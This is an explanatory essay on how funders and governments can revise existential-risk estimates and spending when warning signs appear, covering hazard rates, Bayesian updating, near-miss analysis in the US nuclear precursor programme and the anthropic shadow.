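# Adjusting spending on existential risk when warning signs change

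## Existential risk, hazard rates and precursor events

Governments, companies and philanthropic funders pay for work that lowers the chance of human extinction and of other disasters that humanity could not recover from. This work includes asteroid surveys, vaccine research and making AI systems safe. None of these disasters has happened, so the case for spending depends on estimates of how likely they are.

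That estimate can go out of date. Suppose a foundation bases its yearly grants on a 1 in 10 chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century. Halfway through the year, a company releases a model with an ability that the foundation's advisers had not expected for another five years. The model has harmed nobody, but the foundation still has to decide whether 1 in 10 is the right number and whether to change its grants. A government has the same problem when oceanographers report that a major current has weakened, as does a defence ministry after a false alarm.

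Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from them. By the same test, a pandemic that killed half the world's population would count only if the survivors could never rebuild.

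### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

A probability of catastrophe means little without a time period. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the chance that it happens within a stated period, such as a century.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, explains how to convert a hazard rate into a cumulative risk. If H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, the cumulative risk is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a cumulative risk of about 11 percent. The risk is slightly under 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once, so the hazard in later months matters only if the earlier months passed safely.

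A risk over a century can also be converted back into an annual hazard rate. A risk of 1 in 6 leaves a 5 in 6 chance of avoiding catastrophe, so H is the natural logarithm of 6/5, or about 0.182. Spread evenly over 100 years, that is a hazard rate of about 0.18 percent a year. Aird (2020), a public database of existential risk estimates, gives 0.19 percent for the same risk, after rounding 1 in 6 up to 17 percent.

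Estimates for different periods are hard to compare without converting them to annual rates. Aird's database includes the philosopher John Leslie's 1996 judgement that the risk of extinction over the next five centuries is at least 30 percent. At a constant rate, 30 percent over 500 years is about 0.07 percent a year, or 7 percent a century, which is less than half the 1 in 6 estimate for a century.

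A constant rate is a strong assumption. The same 1 in 6 could come from a hazard of 0.91 percent a year for twenty years and none afterwards, whereas a constant rate would leave people alive in year twenty with a risk of nearly 14 percent over the remaining eighty years. For AI, some forecasters expect the hazard to be very uneven. Gan models an 18-month period of rapid AI progress, using an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of a 75 percent chance that humanity irreversibly loses control of AI during it. That is an average hazard of nearly 8 percent a month, about 500 times the constant monthly rate implied by 1 in 6 a century. The 75 percent is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it illustrates how unevenly risk could be spread over a century.

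Confusing the two quantities also distorts estimates of what a grant achieves. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) lists focusing on cumulative risk, rather than the risk in a given period, as one of the mistakes that inflate the value of protective work. If existential risk is 0.18 percent a year, a programme that removed all of it for one year but left the other 99 years unchanged would lower the century's risk by about 0.15 percentage points.

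### Ord's estimates for the coming century

The best-known figures of this sort come from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and cover the hundred years from its publication. The table gives them as reported in Houlden's economics thesis, *Existential Risk and Pandemic Preparedness Spending* (2021), and adds the constant yearly rate that would produce each figure.

| Source of risk | Chance over the century | Equivalent constant rate per year |
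|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Unaligned AI (AI pursuing ends at odds with human values) | 1 in 10 | 0.105% |
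| Other risks of human origin, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 0.020% |
| Unforeseen risks of human origin | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| All existential risk | 1 in 6 | 0.18% |

Ord warned readers not to take the numbers as precise or completely objective. He wrote that they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability", and that each could easily be three times higher or lower. The rounding is visible in the table, where the separate entries combine to about 18 percent, a little more than 1 in 6, if the risks are independent.

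A factor of three matters far more for some risks than for others. Tripling the climate figure changes the combined total by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Tripling the AI figure, with the others unchanged, raises the total from 18 percent to 36, and cutting it to a third lowers the total to 12. A funder who relies on the 1 in 6 estimate is therefore relying mostly on one judgement about AI.

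Other people's judgements on that point differ enormously. The estimates of existential risk from AI that Aird collected in 2020 range from James Fodor's 0.05 percent to Buck Shlegeris's 50 percent, though Fodor considered only one route to catastrophe, so the gap somewhat overstates the disagreement. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose figure was about 10 percent, called it "kind of a random number". Ord's total, however, is close to the median answer in a 2008 survey of conference participants, which was a 19 percent chance of extinction by 2100. Aird cautions that many estimators had probably seen one another's numbers.

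Better methods would improve estimates of existential risk only to a limited extent. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the evidence, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out that researchers study events that are extremely rare, unprecedented, or the product of several interacting risks, and often have little to go on besides expert judgement. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) compared the methods in use and found no single best one. They also found that people in the field often keep citing badly made estimates when sounder ones exist.

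The numbers are rough, but they matter for budgets. Houlden added the possibility of human extinction to an existing cost-benefit study of a pandemic prevention programme. This at least halved how effective the programme needed to be to pay for itself. The result depends heavily on how much existential risk the programme is assumed to remove, which is also not based on data.

### Three kinds of precursor

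A precursor is an observable event or measurement that is more likely if a catastrophe is near or probable than if it is not. An alarming event that is equally likely either way is not a precursor. Precursors include near misses, measurements of quantities on the causal path to a catastrophe, and milestones in a sequence of developments.

In a near miss, part of the chain of events leading to a catastrophe actually occurs. Engineers have studied near misses most closely. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran 2004), a paper for the US National Academy of Engineering, gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. On several earlier flights, hot gas had leaked past the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets. If the weather had been cold enough on one of those days, the seals would have failed and the shuttle would have been lost.

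For existential risk, the nearest equivalents are nuclear weapons accidents. Houlden cites a US Department of Defense record of 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons in the twentieth century, some of which could have killed millions. Even millions of deaths would not be an existential catastrophe. An accident would have led to one only if it had started a war that did damage from which humanity never recovered. The record is evidence about how often accidents happen, but it provides very little evidence about whether a resulting war would do such damage.

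How much a near miss should change a risk estimate depends on why it did no greater harm. Corcoran describes a steam pipe that burst at the Millstone nuclear plant in the mid-1990s and injured nobody because the workers happened to be at lunch. Since luck prevented the injuries, the burst should raise the estimated probability of an accident. If a safety system had contained the steam as designed, the burst would also be some evidence that the system works, and the estimate might go up or down depending on what people had believed about pipes and safety systems beforehand. A low count of near misses may simply reflect poor record-keeping. Concorde had about half a dozen recorded incidents with burst tyres or objects on the runway before its fatal crash, and Corcoran asks how many more went unnoticed.

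Scientists can take measurements on the causal path without anything having to go wrong first. They can measure the strength of the ocean circulation, for example, or the rate at which ice sheets lose mass. Another example is climate sensitivity, which is roughly the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Ord explains in *The Precipice Revisited* that the UN's climate science panel long put this at 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance that the true figure was higher. The panel's latest assessment narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C.

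The significance of the value depends on how far it lies from what people expected and which part of the range it affects. Under the new range, mild warming is less likely, which is bad news for most climate policy. Extreme warming, which accounted for much of the existential risk, is also less likely. The same result can therefore be a reason to worry more about ordinary climate damage and less about extinction.

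A milestone is a stage that developers must pass, or are likely to pass, on the way to something more dangerous. Gan's model starts from an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project estimates that getting from the first to the second takes a year and a half at full speed.

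Reaching such a milestone is different from narrowly avoiding an accident. People who think AI very dangerous and people who think it fairly safe may both have expected the milestone, so the new information is often when it was reached. Suppose the foundation had expected the dangerous period to begin in the 2040s and now expects it in the 2030s. Its figure of 1 in 10 for the century might hardly change, but its hazard rate for the 2030s would rise a great deal, and work that takes ten years to produce results would suddenly be too slow.

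### A change in the risk and a change in what is known

An estimate of risk can change while the danger stays the same, and an asteroid is the simplest example. Once astronomers have found one, its path is for practical purposes fixed, and it will either hit the Earth or miss, but they don't know its exact orbit. Suppose their observations place it, on the day of closest approach, somewhere along a million-kilometre line that runs through the Earth, with every position equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, so the chance of impact is about 1.3 percent. If more observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2 percent. If further observations shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to zero. The estimated chance of impact for asteroid 2024 YR4 rose and fell in this way in early 2025,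 although the asteroid had not changed course.

The same applies to whole classes of risk. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, astronomers have worked out the paths of 95 percent of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and on that basis put the chance that one this size will hit Earth in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. Their survey changed the estimate of the risk, whereas deflecting an asteroid on a collision course would change the risk itself.

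Ord draws this distinction, writing that when risks turn out lower or higher than people feared, "sometimes we've discovered that they always were." In Ord's account of climate change, cuts in emissions reduced the danger, whereas research on climate sensitivity showed that it had been smaller all along.

The two kinds of change matter equally when someone has to make a decision. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still classes it as an existential risk of its time, because people have to base decisions on the best estimate they have when they make them. So money spent on checking the calculation would not have been wasted.

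The difference does matter when a funder evaluates its results or plans its next step. If the estimate falls because of new data, the funder cannot credit its programme for the fall, and further data may raise the estimate again. If it rises because somebody did something dangerous, there may be an action to reverse or a person to persuade.

AI releases tend to both change the risk and provide information about it. Gan separates the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A release can add to both dangers. A model that arrives five years early also provides information about how fast the field is moving, which would be useful even if the company had not released it.

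The foundation therefore has to work out how much the release should change its estimate of 1 in 10, which it can calculate using Bayes' rule. It then has to decide how much to change its grants in response, since a doubled risk does not by itself justify a doubled budget. It also has to ask whether it should have saved some of last year's money to spend now.

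## How a precursor changes a risk estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives. It requires estimates of how probable each hypothesis was before the evidence, and how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true.

### A warning sign in two possible worlds

Suppose a government's advisers think the world could be one of two kinds. In the high-risk world, the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 50 percent. In the low-risk world, it is 1 percent. The advisers put the chance that they live in the high-risk world at 10 percent. The total risk is therefore (0.10 × 0.50) + (0.90 × 0.01) = 0.059, or 5.9 percent.

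A warning sign then appears. The advisers had judged its probability to be 0.6 in the high-risk world and 0.1 in the low-risk world. The table shows the calculation.

| | High-risk world | Low-risk world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the sign | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Chance of the sign in that world | 60% | 10% | |
| Chance of that world and the sign together | 6% | 9% | 15% |
| Probability after the sign | 40% | 60% | 100% |
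| Chance of catastrophe in that world | 50% | 1% | |
| Contribution to total risk | 20% | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The important step is from the third row to the fourth. The sign had a 15 percent chance of appearing, and 6 of those 15 percentage points came from the high-risk world. Now that it has appeared, the chance that this is the high-risk world is 6 out of 15, or 40 percent, and the total risk is 20.6 percent.

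If the sign had not appeared, the same steps would have lowered the estimate. There is a 4 percent chance that the world is high-risk and no sign appears, and an 81 percent chance that it is low-risk and no sign appears. The probability of the high-risk world would then be 4 out of 85, or 4.7 percent, and the total risk would fall to 3.3 percent. The higher and lower estimates, weighted by their chances of 15 and 85 percent, average to the original 5.9 percent.

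The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Here it is 0.6 divided by 0.1, which is 6. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. The odds on the high-risk world were 1 to 9, so observing the sign raises them to 6 to 9, or a probability of 40 percent.

When a sign appears, only this ratio matters. A much rarer sign, with a 6 percent chance in the high-risk world and a 1 percent chance in the low-risk world, would also raise the total risk to 20.6 percent. Its absence would lower the estimate only to 5.7 percent, because the advisers would not have expected to see it in either world.

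In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell describes the quality of a warning signal by its rates of false positives and false negatives. In the example, these rates are 10 percent and 40 percent, respectively. People easily neglect false positives because, after seeing something alarming, they tend to think about how well it fits the dangerous hypothesis. If the sign appeared in 20 percent of low-risk worlds instead of 10, it would raise the total risk to about 13 percent instead of 20.6.

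The foundation that estimates the risk from AI at 1 in 10 can use odds in the same way, starting from odds of 1 to 9 on catastrophe. If its advisers think the early arrival of the new model is twice as probable in futures that end in catastrophe as in futures that don't, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. If they think it is only 1.2 times as probable, the estimate rises to just under 12 percent. The advisers can use Bayes' rule to see that they disagree about this ratio, but not to work out which ratio is right.

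### When the sign affects the risk directly

The example assumes that the sign changes the risk estimate only by giving evidence about which type of world this is. Someone who already knew that this was the high-risk world would put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent with or without the sign.

This assumption often fails. The event may be dangerous, as when a company releases a hazardous technology. If the event raised the chance of catastrophe in the high-risk world from 50 to 60 percent, the total risk after it would be 24.6 percent. The event may also frighten people into taking precautions. If those precautions halved the risk in the high-risk world, the total would be 10.6 percent, which is still higher than before the event but only about half what the simple calculation gives. The event may also be an early effect of a catastrophe already under way.

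In each of these cases, the advisers can still use Bayes' rule to find the probability of each world. They then need to re-estimate the chance of catastrophe in each world, given what the event has changed.

### What quiet years say about a hazard rate

A model with only two possible worlds is too simple for most purposes, because the yearly hazard rate of a nuclear war or a laboratory accident could have any value. The evidence about that rate often consists of years in which no such event occurred.

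The usual method treats the hazard rate, λ, as unknown but constant. If events happen independently at that rate, the number of events in T years follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly n events is (λT)ⁿe^(−λT)/n!. A gamma distribution describes beliefs about λ before the evidence. It covers positive numbers and has a shape parameter a and a rate parameter b. Its density at λ is proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ), and its mean is a/b.

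Statisticians pair these two distributions because it keeps the arithmetic simple. Multiplying one by the other, as Bayes' rule requires, gives another gamma distribution with shape a + n and rate b + T. Its mean is (a + n)/(b + T). In effect, the prior opinion counts as a record of a events in b years, and the new evidence adds n events and T years to that record.

A prior with a = 1 and b = 100 has a mean of 1 in 100 a year. After 50 years without an event, the mean falls to 1/(100 + 50), or 1 in 150. If one event had happened in those 50 years and people had survived it, the mean would be 2/150, or 1 in 75.

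The more firmly people hold an estimate, the less new evidence moves it. Two advisers might both start from 1 in 100. After 50 quiet years, the estimate of an adviser with a = 10 and b = 1,000 falls only to 1 in 105, while that of an adviser with a = 0.1 and b = 10 falls to 1 in 600.

Fifty years is a short record for estimating the rate of a rare event. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014) illustrates this with India, whose reactors had run for 394 reactor-years without a major accident (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Officials had called this record impeccable. But even if the true rate were one major accident per 1,000 reactor-years, which would be alarming, India would have had about a 67 percent chance of such a record. Starting with no view about the rate, Raju found that the record justified only about 33 percent confidence that the rate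 was below one in 1,000.

The calculation also depends on whether the hazard has stayed the same. The years before a technology existed provide no evidence about its dangers, so the count has to start when the hazard does. If the hazard has grown since then, the early quiet years should count less than the recent ones.

### Adding near misses

The count of past catastrophes is always zero for an event that nobody would survive, so the gamma calculation can only lower the risk estimate. Near misses are one of the few kinds of evidence from experience that can raise it.

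To calculate annual risk from near misses, analysts estimate the chance that each one would have escalated into the full catastrophe, add up those chances, and divide by the number of years in the record. Suppose a country recorded ten near misses in 50 years, and experts judge that each had a 2 percent chance of escalating. The expected number of catastrophes over the period is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. Dividing by 50 gives an annual risk of 0.4 percent, or 1 in 250.

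This estimate rests on much more data than a count of zero, but only for the rate of near misses. Ten events are enough to estimate that rate to within a factor of about two, but they provide much less information about the chance that a near miss escalates. If that chance were 2 percent, all ten would end harmlessly 82 percent of the time, and if it were 10 percent, all ten would end harmlessly 35 percent of the time. The record can't easily distinguish between these two possibilities, yet the yearly risk would be 0.4 percent in the first case and 2 percent in the second.

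The 1 in 250 and the 1 in 150 from quiet years are also not independent estimates, because both come from the same 50 years. The absence of a catastrophe in that time and the harmless ending of all ten near misses are the same fact, so an analyst who applied one correction after the other would count it twice.

A more formal version goes back several decades. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* treats severe accidents as minor incidents that happened to escalate. It starts from engineers' judgements about failure rates and revises them with Bayes' rule as incidents and accidents accumulate.

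### The nuclear regulator's precursor programme

The longest-running use of this method is the Accident Sequence Precursor programme of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses American reactors. A review committee recommended in 1978 that the NRC learn more from operating experience, and the programme began the following year, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant. The programme studies the risk of damage to a reactor's core, which is not an existential risk but poses a similar problem, because the events that could lead to such damage are more common than the damage itself, which is very rare.

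The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two calculations. If an event required the plant to respond, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the conditional core-damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have ended in core damage. If safety equipment was out of order but no event required its use, they calculate how much the fault increased the probability of core damage while it lasted. In both cases, they adjust a computer model of the plant to match what happened.

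Here is a simplified example of the second calculation, with invented numbers. A plant discovers that one of its two backup generators has been broken for a month. The plant loses outside power about once in 20 years, so the chance of a loss in that month was 1 in 240. The other generator fails to start 1 time in 50, and the operators fail to restore power in time 1 time in 10. The chance of core damage that month was therefore 1/240 × 1/50 × 1/10, or about 8 in a million. With both generators working, it would have been about 50 times smaller, so nearly all of the 8 in a million is due to the fault.

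The NRC counts such a fault as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least 1 in a million. A precursor is "important" at 1 in 10,000 or more and "significant" at 1 in 1,000 or more. The threshold can be higher for events such as reactor shutdowns. In March 2024, a transformer fire shut down the reactor at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The probability of core damage given that event was 6 in a million, but the NRC did not count it as a precursor because the threshold for that kind of event at that plant was 18 in a million.

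Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Reviewers set aside 141 and analysed the other 24 in detail, of which nine were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection.

Minarick and Kukielka (1982) published the first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, 52 of them significant. The worst, apart from Three Mile Island, was a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which started when an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the cables. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling, and the NRC now estimates that the fire had a 40 percent chance of leading to core damage.

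From these events, Minarick and Kukielka estimated that the rate of severe core damage had been 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. About half of that came from Three Mile Island. According to the report's preface, the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

*Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports a much lower estimated rate for 1980 and 1981, 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years. Analysts found 58 more precursors in those two years, but the events were less serious. Plants had made some systems more reliable and added protective features. The NRC's list of significant precursors shows a similar change over a longer period, with eight entries for 1977 alone and only four from 1990 onwards, the last in 2002.

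Hunter reports 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of them account for about 65 percent of the total risk from all 74, which a count of near misses that didn't weight them by risk would have hidden. Hunter found no statistically significant upward trend and took this as a sign that oversight remains effective. The evidence for that is weak, because one more event as serious as either of those two would have added about as much risk as the other 72 combined.

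### Criticisms of the programme

The weakest part of the method is the model of the plant. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the NRC's models had failed to capture 30 percent of the American precursors between 2000 and 2010. If analysts have not thought of a route to an accident, they will underestimate how close an event came to causing one that way.

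Reactor-safety specialists in Germany found the same problem. *Lessons learned on probabilistic methodology for precursor analyses* (Babst, Gänssmantel and Wielenberg, 2016) notes that models usually assume passive barriers work as specified, but inspectors have found fire barriers with insulation missing. The models also struggle with faults that last for years. However, reviewers quoted in the NRC's response to the report *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* accepted that completeness remains an issue but thought it unlikely that so many analysts had missed any major source of risk. Both views could be right, since the omissions may be numerous but mostly small. If one of them is large, though, analysts would learn that from an accident.

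Sattison objects to reading long-term trends from the programme's reports. The rules for selecting events and the models for analysing them changed so often that a fall in the numbers may reflect better methods as well as safer plants. Cut-offs also vary by country. Babst and colleagues explain that the threshold for a significant precursor is ten times lower in Germany than in the United States, and that Finland's top category begins at 1 in 10 million.

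The speed of an evaluation matters to anyone who wants to act on its results. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Near-Misses* criticized the NRC's evaluations for often taking years. The NRC has since become much faster, but an analysis may now be complete before a plant reports a second fault that overlapped with the first.

Anyone using the programme's figures to estimate accident rates must also decide how to count an accident that did happen. The NRC gave Three Mile Island a conditional probability of 1. Wheatley and colleagues argue that this over-counts the accident, because the valve that stuck open might have closed. The near-miss sum counts each event by its chance of escalating, so the total will be too high if accidents are counted as 1 while near misses are counted at their small probabilities.

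### Testing fixed estimates against the record

Raju also used accident records to test the safety claims of reactor manufacturers. Their engineers estimate the failure rate of each component and multiply the rates along every chain of failures that could damage the core. The French company Areva used this method to calculate that its EPR reactor would suffer core damage about once in 1.4 million reactor-years. Officials put the rate for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam in India at once in 10 million reactor-years.

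By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counted eight core-damage accidents in that time, or one per 1,906 reactor-years. At Areva's rate, the expected number would have been about 0.01.

Raju applied the same gamma calculation as above, starting with no view about the rate. This gave a probability of about 5 in 10²⁴ that the true rate was as low as Areva's figure. When Raju allowed for safety to have improved by a factor of up to 50 over the decades, the probability was still only about 3 in 10¹⁶. Raju warns against taking these figures as precise, but no reasonable adjustment to the accident count would make the manufacturers' claims plausible if their reactors resembled earlier ones.

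The main weakness of the test is that they may not. Areva's figure is more than 700 times lower than the historical rate, so anyone who accepts it already believes in a larger improvement than Raju's model allows. The historical record shows that reactors in general have been less safe than Areva's figure implies, but it cannot directly show that a new design is also less safe.

Estimates for existing American reactors are more modest and have proved more accurate. Wheatley and colleagues calculate that a rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year would have given an 86 percent chance of no core melt anywhere in about 15,000 reactor-years. There were five by their stricter definition. But when they used American precursors to track the rate over time, they found that it fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to a level consistent with engineers' current estimates of below 1 in 10,000.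 This agreement is less independent than it looks, because the precursors' probabilities come from the same kind of model as the engineers' estimates.

The two-world example shows why very small estimates are fragile. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that Areva's analysis is right, and a 1 percent chance that it missed something and the true rate is 1 in 2,000. The second possibility alone adds 1 in 200,000 to the risk, which is seven times Areva's figure. When a calculation produces an extremely low risk, most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

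### Near misses that show working safeguards

When a safeguard stops a near miss from getting worse, the estimate of risk can rise or fall, depending on what people believed beforehand.

Suppose a dangerous malfunction is expected once in 100 years, and only one safeguard can keep it from causing a disaster. Engineers think it equally likely that the safeguard is weak and fails half the time, or that it is sound and fails 1 time in 50. On average, they expect it to fail 26 percent of the time, so the risk of disaster is 0.26 percent a year. Over the next ten years, one malfunction happens and the safeguard works.

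A sound safeguard was more likely to hold than a weak one, so the engineers lower their estimate of its failure rate from 26 to 18 percent. They must also revise their estimate of how often malfunctions happen, and how much they knew about this beforehand determines whether the estimated risk of disaster rises or falls. If they were unsure of the malfunction rate (a gamma prior with a = 1 and b = 100), their estimate of it rises from 1 to 1.8 percent a year, and the risk of disaster rises to 0.33 percent. If they had good data (a = 20 and b = 2,000), their estimate of the malfunction rate hardly changes, and the risk of disaster falls to 0.19 percent.

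People often take any harmless outcome as evidence that a safeguard works. Debris had struck the space shuttle on numerous flights before *Columbia* was lost in 2003. NASA managers had recognised the strikes as potentially serious, but *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the accident investigators found some complacency had crept in over time. Harmless strikes are only weak evidence that a shuttle can survive them. If each strike had a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the shuttle, it would still survive fifty in a row about 60 percent of the time.

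The oil company BP had similar warnings before its Gulf of Mexico well blew out in 2010. Paté-Cornell writes that the crew ignored several near misses, hoping that because the well had not yet failed catastrophically, it would not do so while they were in charge.

In September 1977, before the precursor programme existed, a pressure relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open, without harming the core. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the core was severely damaged. The NRC later estimated that the Davis-Besse event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, so it should have raised the estimated risk only slightly. The event was more useful for revealing a specific fault that engineers could investigate.

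### Several signs with one cause

If two warning signs are independent within each world, their likelihood ratios multiply. In the two-world example, a second sign with a ratio of 6 would raise the odds on the high-risk world to 36 to 9, a probability of 80 percent, and the total risk to 40.2 percent.

If the second sign is just another report of the first, the risk stays at 20.6 percent. Two newspapers may have spoken to the same official, or three alarming test results may come from the same AI model. Most cases fall between this and full independence, so the estimate should use how probable the second sign was in each world once the first had appeared. If the second sign would follow the first 90 percent of the time in the high-risk world and 60 percent in the low-risk one, it has a ratio of only 1.5, and the risk rises to 25.5 percent.

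Shared causes also make accidents more likely than they appear. The Fukushima plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju points out that if each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion. In 2011 one tsunami disabled 12 of them. The NRC therefore checks whether faults overlapped and analyses them together if they did. It may miss some overlaps, because plants don't usually have to file a report when only one of several duplicate systems fails.

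Analysts disagree about whether to count the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima as one accident or three. Raju counts three, because each reactor also contributes to the total years of operation. Counting three is right for estimating the average rate, but it makes the estimate look more certain than it is, because the gamma calculation treats the meltdowns as independent. When Raju repeated the analysis with Fukushima as a single accident, the conclusion about the manufacturers did not change.

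### The anthropic shadow

Humans could never find their own extinction in records of the past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this biases estimates of the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Scientists base these estimates on how often such events have happened, but they can only observe a past that left observers alive. The three argue that scientists will therefore systematically underestimate how often the deadliest events occur. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could have observed.

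Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is either 1 percent or 0.01 percent, and humanity has survived for 100 years. The chance of surviving that long is 37 percent at the higher rate and 99 percent at the lower, so on the ordinary calculation, survival favours the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. But anyone able to look at the record will find that humanity survived, whichever rate is true. If the calculation takes the existence of an observer for granted, the ratio is 1 and the 100 years provide no evidence for either rate.

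In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion. The supposed bias would resemble survivorship bias, which misleads an investor who studies only the funds still trading into overestimating the returns on funds in general. Thomas argues that using the historical record to estimate catastrophic risks does not produce a bias of this kind.

One reason to doubt the comparison is that the investor has left out the failed funds, while someone estimating extinction risk has left out none of human history. The existence of observers is also evidence about the risk. Suppose a patient takes a pill that is either harmless or kills 63 percent of those who take it. The patient could never have observed the fatal outcome, but on waking the next morning would still be right to think the pill more likely to be harmless than before.

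The anthropic shadow is harder to dismiss if the universe contains very many inhabited planets. Some observers would exist whether the extinction rate was high or low, and all of them would find a past without extinction. Philosophers have not settled how people should reason about being one observer among many, and the answer determines whether these observers should still treat their own survival as evidence for the lower rate.

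Accepting the anthropic shadow makes little practical difference when the record is short. In the earlier example, 50 quiet years lowered the estimated hazard rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 150, whereas somebody who fully accepted the shadow would leave it at 1 in 100. For natural hazards the disagreement could be very large, because 200,000 years of human survival would lower the same starting estimate to about 1 in 200,000 on the ordinary calculation and leave it unchanged under the shadow. But for some of these hazards, such as large asteroids, scientists have survey evidence that does not depend on humanity's survival record.

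Near misses are less affected by the problem because people survive to record them. We still can't observe histories in which a near miss escalated and killed everyone. With ten near misses and a 2 percent chance of escalation each time, that would have happened in only 18 percent of histories. Uncertainty about the 2 percent figure matters far more than these missing histories.

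## What a fixed risk estimate already contains

When the foundation's advisers estimated the risk from AI at 1 in 10, they would have assumed that models would improve, that something would occasionally go wrong, and that governments would react. Their figure is an average over all the futures they thought possible, including those in which warnings appear. Before they revise it in response to news, they need to know how much of that news they had already allowed for.

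### Why possible warnings average out

In the two-world example, the risk estimate rises from 5.9 percent to 20.6 percent if the warning sign appears and falls to 3.3 percent if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, the two later estimates must average to the original 5.9 percent, because every catastrophe either follows the sign or happens without it. Catastrophes that follow the sign contribute 3.1 percentage points of the original risk, and the others contribute 2.8.

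The general rule takes its name from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates someone might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. If one result would raise the estimate, another must lower it. Yudkowsky's example of people breaking the rule is the witch trials, where an accused woman's flight was taken as proof of her guilt, and her staying as proof that the devil had detained her. An adviser makes the same mistake by treating an accident report from an AI company as proof of danger and the lack of one as proof of a cover-up.

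The rule covers the whole spread of someone's beliefs as well as the average. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) gives the example of an analyst who doesn't know how often a trial succeeds and whose best guess is half the time. The analyst imagines running it twice. On the analyst's assumptions, there is a 30 percent chance of two successes, which would raise the best guess to two thirds, a 40 percent chance of one, which would leave it at a half, and a 30 percent chance of none, which would lower it to a third. Averaging the three possible later sets of beliefs, weighted by their chances, gives back exactly the beliefs the analyst started with. Imagining future warnings is therefore no reason to change an estimate, unless doing so reveals that the estimate was careless.

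Under this rule, a forecast can still be more likely to move one way than the other. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that many sound forecasts drift steadily in one direction, especially forecasts of whether something will happen by a certain date. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year. The chance of a war by the end of a ten-year period is 9.6 percent at the start and 8.6 percent after one year without war. A forecaster can be 99 percent sure of making that small reduction, which offsets a 1 percent chance of a jump to 100 percent.

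### Expected and surprising milestones

A milestone that people expected therefore can't raise their risk estimate by much. If they gave it a 90 percent chance of happening, its arrival can multiply the estimate by at most 1/0.9, which would raise the foundation's 10 percent to 11.1 percent. A milestone they gave a 20 percent chance could raise the same 10 percent to as much as 50 percent.

These are upper limits. A milestone reaches them only if it happens in every future that ends in catastrophe.

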